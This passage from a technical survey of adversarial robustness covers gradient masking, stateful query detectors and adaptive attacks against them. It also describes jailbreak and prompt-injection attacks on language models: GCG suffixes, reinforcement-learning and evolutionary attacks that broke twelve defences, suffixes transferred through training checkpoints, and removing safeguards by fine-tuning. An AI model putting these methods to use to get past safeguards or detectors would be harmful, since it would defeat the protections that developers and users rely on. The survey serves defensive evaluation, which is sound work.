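Gradient Confusion never changes the top label, so the protected model gives every image, altered or not, the same label as the bare model. The two models therefore have exactly the same adversarial examples. An attacker with the weights can discard the last step and run PGD on the undefended classifier, and every adversarial example this finds will also fool the protected model. The same is true of Random Logit Scaling.

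An attacker doesn't even need the weights, because a decision-based attack gets the same answers as it would from the undefended model, as with the scaled classifier described earlier. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges this limitation. Javeri and colleagues tested only score-based attacks because these are generally stronger, but that may no longer be true once the scores are false. In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of images after 1,000 queries, with a smaller budget than the one used for the Square Attack's 30.71% result. The experiments used different models, so this doesn't show that a decision-based attack would do better here, but it is a good reason to test one.

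The adaptive tests of Gradient Confusion are also unconvincing. On the vision transformer, the Square Attack succeeded 24.04% of the time when it averaged repeated answers and 30.12% with the Pendulum method, both below the 33.83% that the ordinary Square Attack reached in the main experiment. Neither adaptive attack exploits anything specific to Gradient Confusion. Averaging can't help against a defence that returns the same answer every time, and Pendulum targets the waves in AAA.

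### Watching for suspicious queries

Query attacks submit many near-identical images, which a company can look for. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) points out that most research had treated defences as examining each input separately, although the owner of a hosted model can store earlier queries. The paper's system compares each query with others from the same account and bans the account if they are too similar.

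Blacklight, a later system, assumes that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. It rounds the pixel values, computes short fingerprints of overlapping stretches of the image, and keeps 50 of them. If a new query shares too many fingerprints with an earlier query from any account, Blacklight rejects it. Its designers reported that no attack succeeded, even when attackers slightly rotated, shifted and enlarged each query to disguise it.

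In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) present a two-stage attack. They noticed that an attacker can learn something from each rejection about what the system treats as similar.

1. Send queries with different amounts of random change to find the smallest amount that usually gets an answer.
2. Run an ordinary query attack with changes of about that size. If the system rejects a query, draw another at random and carry on.

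They tried this on 100 CIFAR-10 images protected by Blacklight, with a budget of 0.05. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Ordinary version | With disguised queries | Adaptive version | Average queries when the adaptive version succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (scores) | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square (scores) | 0% | 33% | 93% | 218 |
| HopSkipJump (labels) | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
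| SurFree (labels) | 0% | 1% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary (labels) | 0% | 0% | 98% | 3,302 |

NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended model, so Blacklight less than doubled the number of queries required. Larger photographs were harder to attack. The adaptive NES attack still succeeded on all of them, averaging 10,551 queries, but HopSkipJump succeeded on only half. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost between $1 and $18 on commercial services.

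The system that bans accounts did no better. The attackers ran ordinary attacks and opened a new account after each ban. The Square Attack needed two accounts on average and HopSkipJump needed 21.

Making Blacklight stricter, by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, increased the share of harmless images it rejected from 0.2% to 0.9%. A service that receives a million harmless queries a day would wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. All the adaptive attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such systems can detect and relates them to the rate of false alarms. Some honest customers naturally send similar images, such as stills from a security camera (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial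 Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, 2026).

As *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues, the underlying weakness may be that defenses compare each query with one earlier query at a time, which lets an attacker stay just below the threshold by adjusting the size and direction of each change. Newer attacks may evade detection without such tuning. The label-only method in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* chooses its queries with enough randomness to avoid matching fingerprints. Blacklight detected none of this method's attacks, but it detected 95% to 100% of the attacks by rival methods.

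Even a perfect detector of search queries would not stop a white-box attacker, who searches on a private copy of the model and sends the company only the finished image. A transfer attacker who already has a substitute model also sends only the finished image.

### Training against transfer attacks

Unlike the defences above, ensemble adversarial training changes the classifier itself. Tramèr and colleagues proposed it to remedy the degenerate minimum. Some of the training examples come from other models, whose parameters stay fixed.

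The table shows the percentage of photographs that each of three versions of Inception ResNet v2 mislabelled, with a budget of 16/256. The last column gives the percentage for the most damaging of 20 transfer attacks.

| Training | No attack | One-step white-box attack | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| On its own one-step examples | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
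| Ensemble adversarial training | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The ensemble-trained model's error rate rose by only 6.8 percentage points under the worst transfer attack. Stronger white-box attacks still worked against it. Tramèr and colleagues report that its error rates under multi-step attacks, and under an attack that takes a random step and then a gradient step, were similar to those of the earlier Inception v3 model. The random-step attack made Inception v3 mislabel 64.8% of images. They argued that these stronger attacks would help a black-box attacker only if they transferred reliably, which they didn't at the time.

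The model won the first round of a 2017 competition in which entrants attacked one another's defences without access to the parameters. Under attack, it scored 95.3% on a deliberately easy set of images, compared with 97.9% without attacks. The overall winner of the final round also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some attacks. A model's average accuracy against the available black-box attacks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy against the worst one.

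By 2020, researchers had found ways to make adversarial examples transfer much better. The strongest attack used the gradients of skip connections, which carry signals past some of a network's layers. With almost the same budget as the original tests, it raised the ensemble-trained model's error rate from 27.0% to 78%. Withstanding 20 earlier black-box attacks hadn't even shown that the model would withstand a new black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues had proved a limit on the errors that future attackers could cause, but only for attackers not much stronger than the ones used in training.

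### Is black-box security a reasonable goal?

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, make the best case for settling for black-box security. They argue that a company should keep its weights secret, return only labels, limit the number of queries and monitor its customers, then train the model to resist the remaining attacks, mainly those transferred from models that anyone can download. Their attacker can use any public model but can't train one or send long series of queries. This describes someone trying to get past a login check or a malware scanner, where one failed attempt may be enough to get caught.

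PubDef trains a classifier on adversarial examples from three or four public models, chosen for their different training methods. Sitawarin and colleagues tested it against attacks generated with 11 methods on 24 public models and reported its accuracy under the most damaging combination of method and model.

| Model | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst transfer attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, worst transfer attack |
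|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.3% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Best white-box adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 17 percentage points, while PubDef lowers it by less than two. Few companies would accept a 17-point loss to stop an attacker they may never face.

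PubDef's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 88.6% against attackers who use public models but 0% under a white-box PGD attack, where the attacker has the weights. This is the clearest real counterpart to the secret-string example.

The choice between PubDef and adversarial training therefore depends on how likely an attacker is to get the weights. The strong adversarially trained models in the benchmark described earlier kept about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack. If adversarial training gives 68.8% accuracy without a leak and 50% with one, while PubDef gives 88.6% and 0%, PubDef does better on attacked images as long as the chance of a leak is below about 28%. This rough calculation leaves out PubDef's higher accuracy on clean images, which would favour it further.

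A model on a well-guarded server could leak at any time while it is in use, so 28% may be a less comfortable margin than it seems. One leak is enough to give an attacker full access, and the company may never find out. Although the company can tighten a query limit after an attack, it can't take back a leaked file. Owners also publish weights on purpose. Tramèr and colleagues released their model after the first round of the competition, and other entrants could then attack it with full access. If an app runs its classifier on the customer's phone, the attacker may have the file from the first day.

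An attacker can also get close to white-box access without a leak. If a company builds its classifier by lightly retraining a public model, the public version may be an excellent substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues found that PubDef also resists attacks transferred from public models it hadn't trained on, but they assume that the attacker can't train a new model. That assumption is doubtful for small images, since the CIFAR-10 copying attack described earlier took less than an hour. That attack needed many queries, though, so for small images a strict query limit would protect the model better than the difficulty of training a substitute.

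## Does the same gap appear in language models?

A similar gap appears in language models. Several defences that had withstood gradient-guided attacks later failed against attacks that used only the model's answers or scores, or against prompts people wrote by hand. The cause is partly different. A language model's gradient is a poor guide for attackers even when nobody has tried to hide it, whereas PGD usually fails on an image classifier only if something has made the gradient unreliable.

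The attacks have two main goals. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while working for somebody else. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, so a high figure in this section means a weak defence.

### Text has no small steps

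A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and backpropagation can compute a gradient for those numbers just as it does for pixels. But an attacker who raises a pixel value by 1/255 gets another valid image, while an embedding that has moved slightly along the gradient usually matches no token at all. The attacker has to jump to a different token, and the gradient only estimates what the jump will do:

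L(new) − L(old) ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the two tokens. L measures how far the model is from giving the response the attacker wants, so the attacker tries to lower L.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, z, and the loss is 2 − z + z². The current token is at z = 0, where the loss is 2 and the slope is −1. The only other tokens are at 0.5 and 2. Extrapolating from the gradient gives losses of 1.5 and 0, which makes the second token look much better. The actual losses are 1.75 and 4. The gradient is exact at z = 0, but the token at 2 is too far away for it to give a useful estimate.

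*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) measured how reliable this estimate is in Gemma 2 2B. The goal was to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model, not to attack it, but the method used the same gradient estimate as the attacks do. Among the swaps the gradient had shortlisted, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly from the top of the ranking to the bottom, though the few very large improvements tended to come from the top. Choosing tokens without the gradient also turned up many helpful swaps that the gradient had ranked badly.

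### Gradient-guided prompt search

In 2023, researchers weren't sure whether text attacks failed because the models were robust or because the attacks were weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested this by using brute force to find adversarial inputs, then checking whether the attacks could find any in the same search space. Brute force found adversarial inputs even where the attacks failed, so the failures were poor evidence of robustness.

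*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stronger attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a request. This adversarial suffix often looks like gibberish. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The loss is lower when the model is more likely to begin its response by agreeing to the request, on the theory that a model that has started to comply will continue.

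GCG produced harmful responses for 99 of 100 test requests on Vicuna, an open model. It also made the model reproduce a chosen target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for an older method that used the same kind of gradient but chose in advance which position to change. Two other optimisers never succeeded at this task. An attacker who has the gradient can therefore still fail badly if the search method that uses it is poor.

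GCG is a white-box attack, but it relies on trial and error much more than PGD does. It usually takes 500 steps with 512 trials each, for a total of 256,000 runs of the model for one 20-token suffix. PGD often needs about a hundred gradient steps for an image.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. They used four kinds of attack:

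- gradient-guided search, using GCG;
- reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks, receives scores and is retrained on the results;
- evolutionary search, in which one language model rewrites the most promising attempts, another grades them, and the attacker may query the target up to 800 times;
- a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

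The reinforcement-learning attacker mostly relied on the probabilities the target assigned to certain text, which makes it a score-based attacker. The evolutionary search relied mainly on the target's visible output, although it also received the confidence scores of any separate detector.

The table gives the highest-profile result for each defence. The evolutionary search figures are for a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. The tests differ, so the rows aren't a ranking.

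| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | marks which text the model should trust | evolutionary search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | evolutionary search | 95% |
| RPO | adds an instruction optimised to prevent harmful answers | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | retrains the model to break off harmful answers | reinforcement learning | 100% |
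| StruQ | trains the model to ignore instructions in data | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | does the same by training on preferred responses | evolutionary search | 96% |
| Protect AI | flags suspicious text with a separate classifier | evolutionary search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | does the same with another classifier | evolutionary search | 94% |
| PIGuard | does the same, trained to raise fewer false alarms | evolutionary search | 71% |
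| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | evolutionary search | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret key | reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | reruns the job without the user's request and compares the actions | evolutionary search | 89% |

Attack success depended on the underlying model as well as the defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted all of the benchmark's ready-made injections without any added defence, but evolutionary search succeeded against it 75% of the time. With the various defences in place, the search's success rate ranged from 47% to 81%. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search budget would have raised these figures too.

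Keeping MELON's design secret helped a little, but an attacker who knew nothing about it still usually succeeded. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with details of how it worked.

People did better than the software. Of the 29 scenarios both attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while evolutionary search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Even so, this differs sharply from attacks on image classifiers, where a simple program running PGD beats anything a person could do by hand.

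### How did gradient search compare?

Nasr and colleagues used gradient search on only one of the twelve defences, RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. They considered gradient attacks on text too unreliable to recommend, so the study doesn't show how GCG would have performed against the other eleven.

The better evidence of a gap comes from comparing the defences' original GCG tests with later black-box attacks. Data Sentinel reported missing almost no GCG attacks. StruQ and SecAlign, the predecessor of Meta-SecAlign, reported that GCG had low or near-zero success rates against them. Black-box attacks then overcame Data Sentinel, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

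However, some of that gap may come from the attacks' different budgets. GCG typically adds about 20 tokens, while the successful black-box attacks were often several sentences of ordinary-looking text. Comparing the two is a little like comparing image attacks with different values of ε. A white-box attacker could also have written several sentences, or run the same reinforcement learning on a private copy of the model.

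### Do these defences hide their gradients?

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer parallel with gradient masking, using the same kind of suffix in both directions. It examines defences that retrain the model. Standard GCG succeeded on only 6% of 50 test cases against a version of Llama 3 8B defended with SecAlign, and running it for more steps barely helped.

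The researchers then used checkpoints, the intermediate copies of the model that a developer saves while training the defence. They attacked an early, weak checkpoint first, then used the resulting suffix as the starting point for attacking the next checkpoint, and so on up to the finished model. This raised the success rate to as much as 96%. Outsiders don't normally have the checkpoints, but anyone with the original and defended weights can approximate them by blending the two. This approximation worked on 90% of 20 test cases.

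They also looked for a single suffix that would work on many different prompts, and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a separately released model with a newer version of the defence. The table shows how often each suffix succeeded on 198 new prompts.

| How the suffix was found on the first model | Used unchanged on the new model (black-box) | After more GCG steps on the new model (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
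| Standard GCG | 0% | 0%, after 5,000 steps |
| GCG through the checkpoints | 63.9% | 78.3%, after 5 steps |

A white-box attack with 5,000 gradient-guided steps succeeded on none of the prompts, but a transfer attack succeeded on 63.9% of them. On an image classifier, this would be a strong sign of gradient masking.

In the bottom right figure, five steps of GCG were enough to improve the transferred suffix, so the new model's gradient was useful once the search had a good starting point. The defence seems instead to have moved the working suffixes away from where GCG normally starts, without flattening the loss around them. Yang and colleagues didn't measure the gradients directly, so some gradient masking could also have occurred.

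Saturation may affect language models too, since they use the same softmax function as image classifiers. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) describes a variant of GCG that replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on the differences between logits, which can reduce vanishing gradients. Mahmood and colleagues fixed their attack on ballot-reading models in almost the same way.

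### Following the wrong objective

A gradient attack can also fail because it lowers a loss that has little to do with whether the attack succeeds. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) gives an example in which GCG raised the probability of the desired opening to over 60%, but the model then completed its answer harmlessly. Lowering the loss further wouldn't have helped. Dummy-class image defences cause AutoAttack to fail in a similar way, by giving it an easy target that is of no use to the attacker.

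Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with a different goal, which was to maximise

E[R(y)]

where y is a response the model might give, R(y) is a judge model's rating of how harmful it is, and E is the average over possible responses. They kept the rest of GCG the same. Against Llama 3 with Circuit Breakers, the success rate rose from 2% to 50%. It also roughly doubled on ordinary Llama 3 8B, so the old objective had overstated the robustness of models with and without the defence.

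The attack success rate against Circuit Breakers rose from 2% under standard GCG to 50% with a better loss function, and to 100% in the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues. The 50% result shows that much of the difference came from the choice of loss. Without it, a reader might conclude that white-box attacks don't work on Circuit Breakers.

White-box attacks have kept improving. The AI-designed attacks in *Claudini* made Meta-SecAlign-70B produce a harmless test word in 100% of 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after careful tuning. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that screens messages for harmful content, they succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 48%. Most of the gain came from combining and tuning published methods, so the earlier figures understated what existing ideas could do.

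### From open models to closed ones

An attacker without a model's weights can run GCG on open models and submit the resulting suffix to the closed one. When Zou and colleagues did this in 2023, their suffixes succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude. The researchers suggested that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the models used to make the suffixes, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

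Recent results are just as uneven. *TAO-Attack* (2026) made one suffix on Vicuna and reported an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models were low, though higher than those of earlier methods. *SALSA* (2026) found that a competing method's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which open models its training suffixes came from. Yang and colleagues saw the same dependence when the target was an open Llama model. A suffix made on another Llama model transferred well, but suffixes made on Mistral and Qwen models didn't work at all.

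Developers can also try to make suffixes less useful to attackers. *Snare* (2026) presents a defence meant to ensure that an attack either fails or uses a traceable suffix. For suffixes made on Llama 3 8B, the defence lowered the success of transfer attacks by an average of 12.75% on open models and 4.33% on closed ones. The 4.33% drop could still be a large share of the successful attacks on closed models if few suffixes worked on them to begin with.

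The closed models in these tests are all at least a year old, so the rates may not apply to models sold now. As with images, a low transfer rate is weak evidence of security. Attackers can also use methods other than suffixes. The evolutionary search that succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini didn't need a substitute model or a gradient.

### What open weights allow

An attacker who has an image classifier's weights must still submit the altered image to somebody else's copy, so changing their own copy achieves nothing. The same is true of prompt injection, where the victim runs the model. But someone who has a language model's weights and wants a harmful answer can get it from their own copy, so they can alter the model instead of the prompt.

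A white-box attacker can alter the numbers inside the model as it runs. The original evaluation of Circuit Breakers included an attack that adjusts the input embeddings freely, without requiring them to match real tokens. It succeeded 15.7% of the time on a Mistral model and 9.6% on a Llama model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) questioned these low figures because an attack with no limit on its changes should nearly always succeed. Changing the optimiser and the starting point raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Also generating 20 responses during each attack, and counting any harmful one as a success, raised both rates to 100%. Part of that last increase comes from having more chances, but a user who wants one harmful answer can also generate many responses.

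An attacker can also retrain the model. *TamperBench* (2026) collects attacks that remove a model's safeguards through further training, and notes that methods that need little compute have made this increasingly accessible. Some of these methods change only a small set of added parameters. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences, and *TamperBench* was built to compare them under the same conditions.

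This limits what prompt tests can establish. The containment argument in the second section considered only attacks that choose an input. Retraining changes the model itself, so even a proof that no prompt could make an open model give a harmful answer wouldn't cover a retrained copy. A safety claim about an open model based only on prompt tests leaves out one of the easiest attacks. The same problem arises if a closed model leaks or its owner lets customers fine-tune it.

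Tampering tests may also be useful for closed models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some tampering attacks correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks. A developer could therefore use tampering to get some warning of prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet, though the correlation may not hold for a new model.

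### No fixed budget and no simple score

Researchers usually agree on what counts as an adversarial example for images, but they have no agreed equivalent of ε for language models. A 20-token limit on suffixes is convenient for researchers, but a real attacker may write a page, hold a long conversation or rephrase the request completely. *Position* (2025) argues that adversarial problems have become less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate since the field turned to language models.

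Judging success is also harder. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used Zou and colleagues' rule, which counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrases from a list that included apologies. Under this rule, harmless nonsense counted as a success, and a harmful answer containing the word "illegal" counted as a failure.

Researchers now often use another model as the grader, but an attack can fool the grader instead of the target. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand because their reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes raised its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 responses from each of their two models and found one that the grader had wrongly counted as harmful. Among 20 that it had counted as harmless, three were harmful.

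Measured robustness is a reliable upper limit on true robustness for image models, but these errors make it unreliable for language models. If a grader wrongly counts harmless answers as harmful, the model can be more robust than the test suggests. Prompt-injection tests are less prone to this problem when success means a specific action, such as sending a particular email, because software can check whether it happened. Even then, the competition needed human judges to settle some appeals.

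Independent tests of language-model defences are also expensive. Outsiders had broken more than 50 image defences, but *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicted that they were unlikely to break as many language-model defences, because the models cost so much to run and the attacks are so inefficient. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve within the year, but their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who have more computing power than most. Cheaper automated attacks like those in *Claudini* could let smaller groups do the same, at least for models whose weights are public.

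## How can testers tell gradient masking from real robustness?

A robustness figure alone doesn't show whether the model was robust or the attack was weak. Testers can get a better idea by running several attacks on the same model and checking whether an attack that should succeed more often than another succeeds less often. Athalye and colleagues listed four such results as warning signs of gradient masking. Every masking defence they knew of showed at least one, though they said the list might not catch every case.

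### Four warning signs

A one-step attack doing better than an iterative one suggests gradient masking. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then search for a better one, so it should fool the model at least as often. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum, where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere within the budget. But this sign can be absent when gradients are masked, because both attacks may follow the same useless gradient. On the scaled-up cat-or-dog classifier, neither FGSM nor PGD changes the original image, so FGSM never does better than PGD.

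Masking is also likely if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, since the containment argument implies that the white-box attack missed adversarial examples that exist. A less successful black-box attack doesn't rule masking out, because the tester may have chosen a poor substitute model or allowed too few queries. Some masking also stops score-based attacks, as it did on the scaled-up classifier.

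With an unlimited budget, an attack should succeed on every image, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. One of the ballot-reading models failed this check, keeping 100% accuracy under an attack that could have replaced the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same plain grey. A model without randomness must give all these grey images the same label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. Passing either check is weak evidence against gradient masking, because a huge budget may let PGD escape from a flat or bumpy region that would trap it at 8/255.

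The last sign is that random sampling finds adversarial examples when gradient-based attacks don't. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. Random sampling is normally a very poor way to attack an image classifier, so if a gradient-based attack does worse, its gradients must be very misleading. For the same reason, a random search that finds nothing is only weak evidence of robustness. If adversarial examples fill a billionth of the permitted region, 100,000 random points have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one.

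A programming mistake or a badly chosen step size can produce the same signs. Either way, the tester learns that the attack is poor and needs fixing, but even passing all of these checks cannot establish that an attack is good.

### Kernel machines

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used one of these comparisons well in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*. They found that kernel machines, which classify an input by its weighted similarity to the training examples, were mostly more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks. To check whether masking had exaggerated the difference, they repeated their PGD tests with SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs.

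SPSA was weaker than PGD on every type of model except the Laplacian random-feature classifier. This classifier is a fast approximation to a kernel machine, built from thousands of randomly chosen waves. The table compares its accuracy with that of a Laplacian support vector machine (SVM), a kernel machine that showed no sign of masking. Both were tested on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters.

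| Budget | Random features: PGD | Random features: SPSA | SVM: PGD | SVM: SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.43% | 89.43% | 90.54% | 90.54% |
| 1/255 | 87.22% | 77.11% | 89.87% | 90.27% |
| 8/255 | 84.62% | 30.12% | 82.89% | 88.32% |
| 20/255 | 81.08% | 8.55% | 60.43% | 83.66% |
| 55/255 | 59.37% | 8.04% | 0.91% | 51.21% |

The random-feature classifier would look like the more robust of the two at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and above if PGD were the only test. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's waves, some of which have extremely high frequencies. Such waves would make the gradient misleading, as the ripple did in the toy model.

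They are right that this classifier masks gradients, because the adversarial examples that SPSA found are real, but their verdict that the other models don't is less certain. They averaged only 16 random directions per gradient estimate, or 32 for one family of models, and each KMNIST image has 784 pixels. Even on a smooth model, an estimate from 16 directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient. PGD could therefore outperform SPSA even if the gradients it used were fairly poor. For comparison, the attack that broke k-Winner-Take-All used 20,000 probes at every step. Given the SPSA results, the other models probably don't mask gradients as severely as the random-feature classifier does, but the test could have missed milder masking.

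### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to tune each attack by hand, which was a common source of inflated results. Its standard version combines three white-box attacks with the Square Attack. Two of the three are the versions of PGD mentioned earlier. APGD-CE perturbs the input to raise the cross-entropy loss, while APGD-T uses a different loss and targets other classes one at a time.

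The different loss in APGD-T is a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its simplest form, for a true class y, this is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, the DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives the same answer. Large logits can therefore reduce the gradient of the cross-entropy to zero without affecting the gradient of the DLR.

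The Square Attack can check for gradient masking because it doesn't use gradients. If it fools the model on many images where the first three attacks failed, the gradients those attacks relied on were probably misleading.

Some researchers report AutoAttack results without running all four of its attacks. Yadav and colleagues, for example, use the name for APGD-CE alone, the attack that saturation affects most.

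### Arguing from the order of attack strengths

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the warning signs to argue that their module, A3, doesn't obfuscate gradients. A3 rescales the signals inside a network to weaken the ones that attacks exploit. They report that accuracy falls as PGD takes more steps and as the budget grows, and that the Square Attack does less damage than the three white-box attacks in AutoAttack.

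These results show that the gradient is still useful, but it could be much less useful than before. The table gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The middle row is for the network trained with A3 and tested with the module switched off.

| Model | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without A3 | 85.04% | 47.51% | 44.28% |
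| Trained with A3, then switched off | 85.11% | 48.87% | 46.72% |
| With A3 | 84.37% | 57.01% | 47.28% |

A3 adds 9.5 points of accuracy under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, so about two thirds of the apparent gain disappears under the stronger attack. The middle row is more revealing, because switching the trained module on raises accuracy by 8.1 points under PGD but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. This suggests that the module mainly makes PGD less effective at test time. The three-point gain may still be real. Testers could check this by generating adversarial examples with A3 switched off and then trying them with it switched on.

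Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, make a different argument about EMS-YOLO, an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in pulses. Ten steps of PGD cut its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042, while 100 steps of APGD, a stronger attack, left it slightly higher at 0.056. Kang and Baek acknowledge that this looks like obfuscated gradients, but argue that the gradients must be informative, partly because white-box PGD worked while images transferred from other models had almost no effect, which is the reverse of the usual sign of obfuscation.

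Kang and Baek are right that the gradients carry information, since PGD could hardly have done so much damage otherwise. The failed transfer attacks add little evidence against masking, because adversarial images made on differently built detectors might not transfer to this one even if its gradients were badly masked. They ran no query attacks and left the full AutoAttack for later work.

The odd ordering is weak evidence of masking in any case. Both attacks were meant to make detections disappear, and APGD removed 89% of them while PGD removed 29%. The two accuracy scores also differ by less than 0.03, the amount by which the clean score could vary between runs. However, ten steps of PGD removed 99.6% of the detections made by a comparable ordinary detector. EMS-YOLO's gradient therefore seems harder to follow, so partial masking remains possible.

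### When black-box attacks fail as well

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a model that shows much clearer signs of gradient masking, and a simple change that almost removes those signs. They placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with extremely small updates. The front end contains no rounding or other operation that would obviously break the gradient, and it barely changes the image.

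They also built randomised ensembles, which pick one of three models at random for each query. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The BPDA attack ignores the front end when it computes the gradient.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 91% | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| One ResNet-18 with a front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
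| Three ResNet-18s, chosen at random | 92% | 2% | 76% | not needed |
| Three with front ends, chosen at random | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD, a white-box attack, but not the Square Attack, which is black-box. Choosing a model at random doesn't stop PGD but does stop the Square Attack, presumably because the scores change whenever a different model is used. A defence that combines the front end with random choice resists both attacks. A tester who ran only these two attacks on it would measure robust accuracy of 89% and 74%, when the true figure is at most 3%.

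The results were even more misleading when Boytsov and colleagues added front ends to classifiers that had already had some adversarial training. With a single model, accuracy was 92.4% under gradient-based attacks and fell to 41.0% when the Square Attack was added, which strongly suggested gradient masking. With a randomised ensemble, adding the Square Attack reduced accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%, but adversarial examples made on the same classifiers without their front ends reduced it to 18.2%.

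Other checks still pointed to masking. The accuracy of the models with front ends fell unusually slowly as the budget grew, and stayed above zero even when the attacker could replace the whole image. For comparison, the researchers also tested ordinary adversarially trained models. On one, PGD reduced accuracy to 42%, while a version that estimated the gradient from scores reduced it to 53%, so PGD was the stronger attack, as expected.

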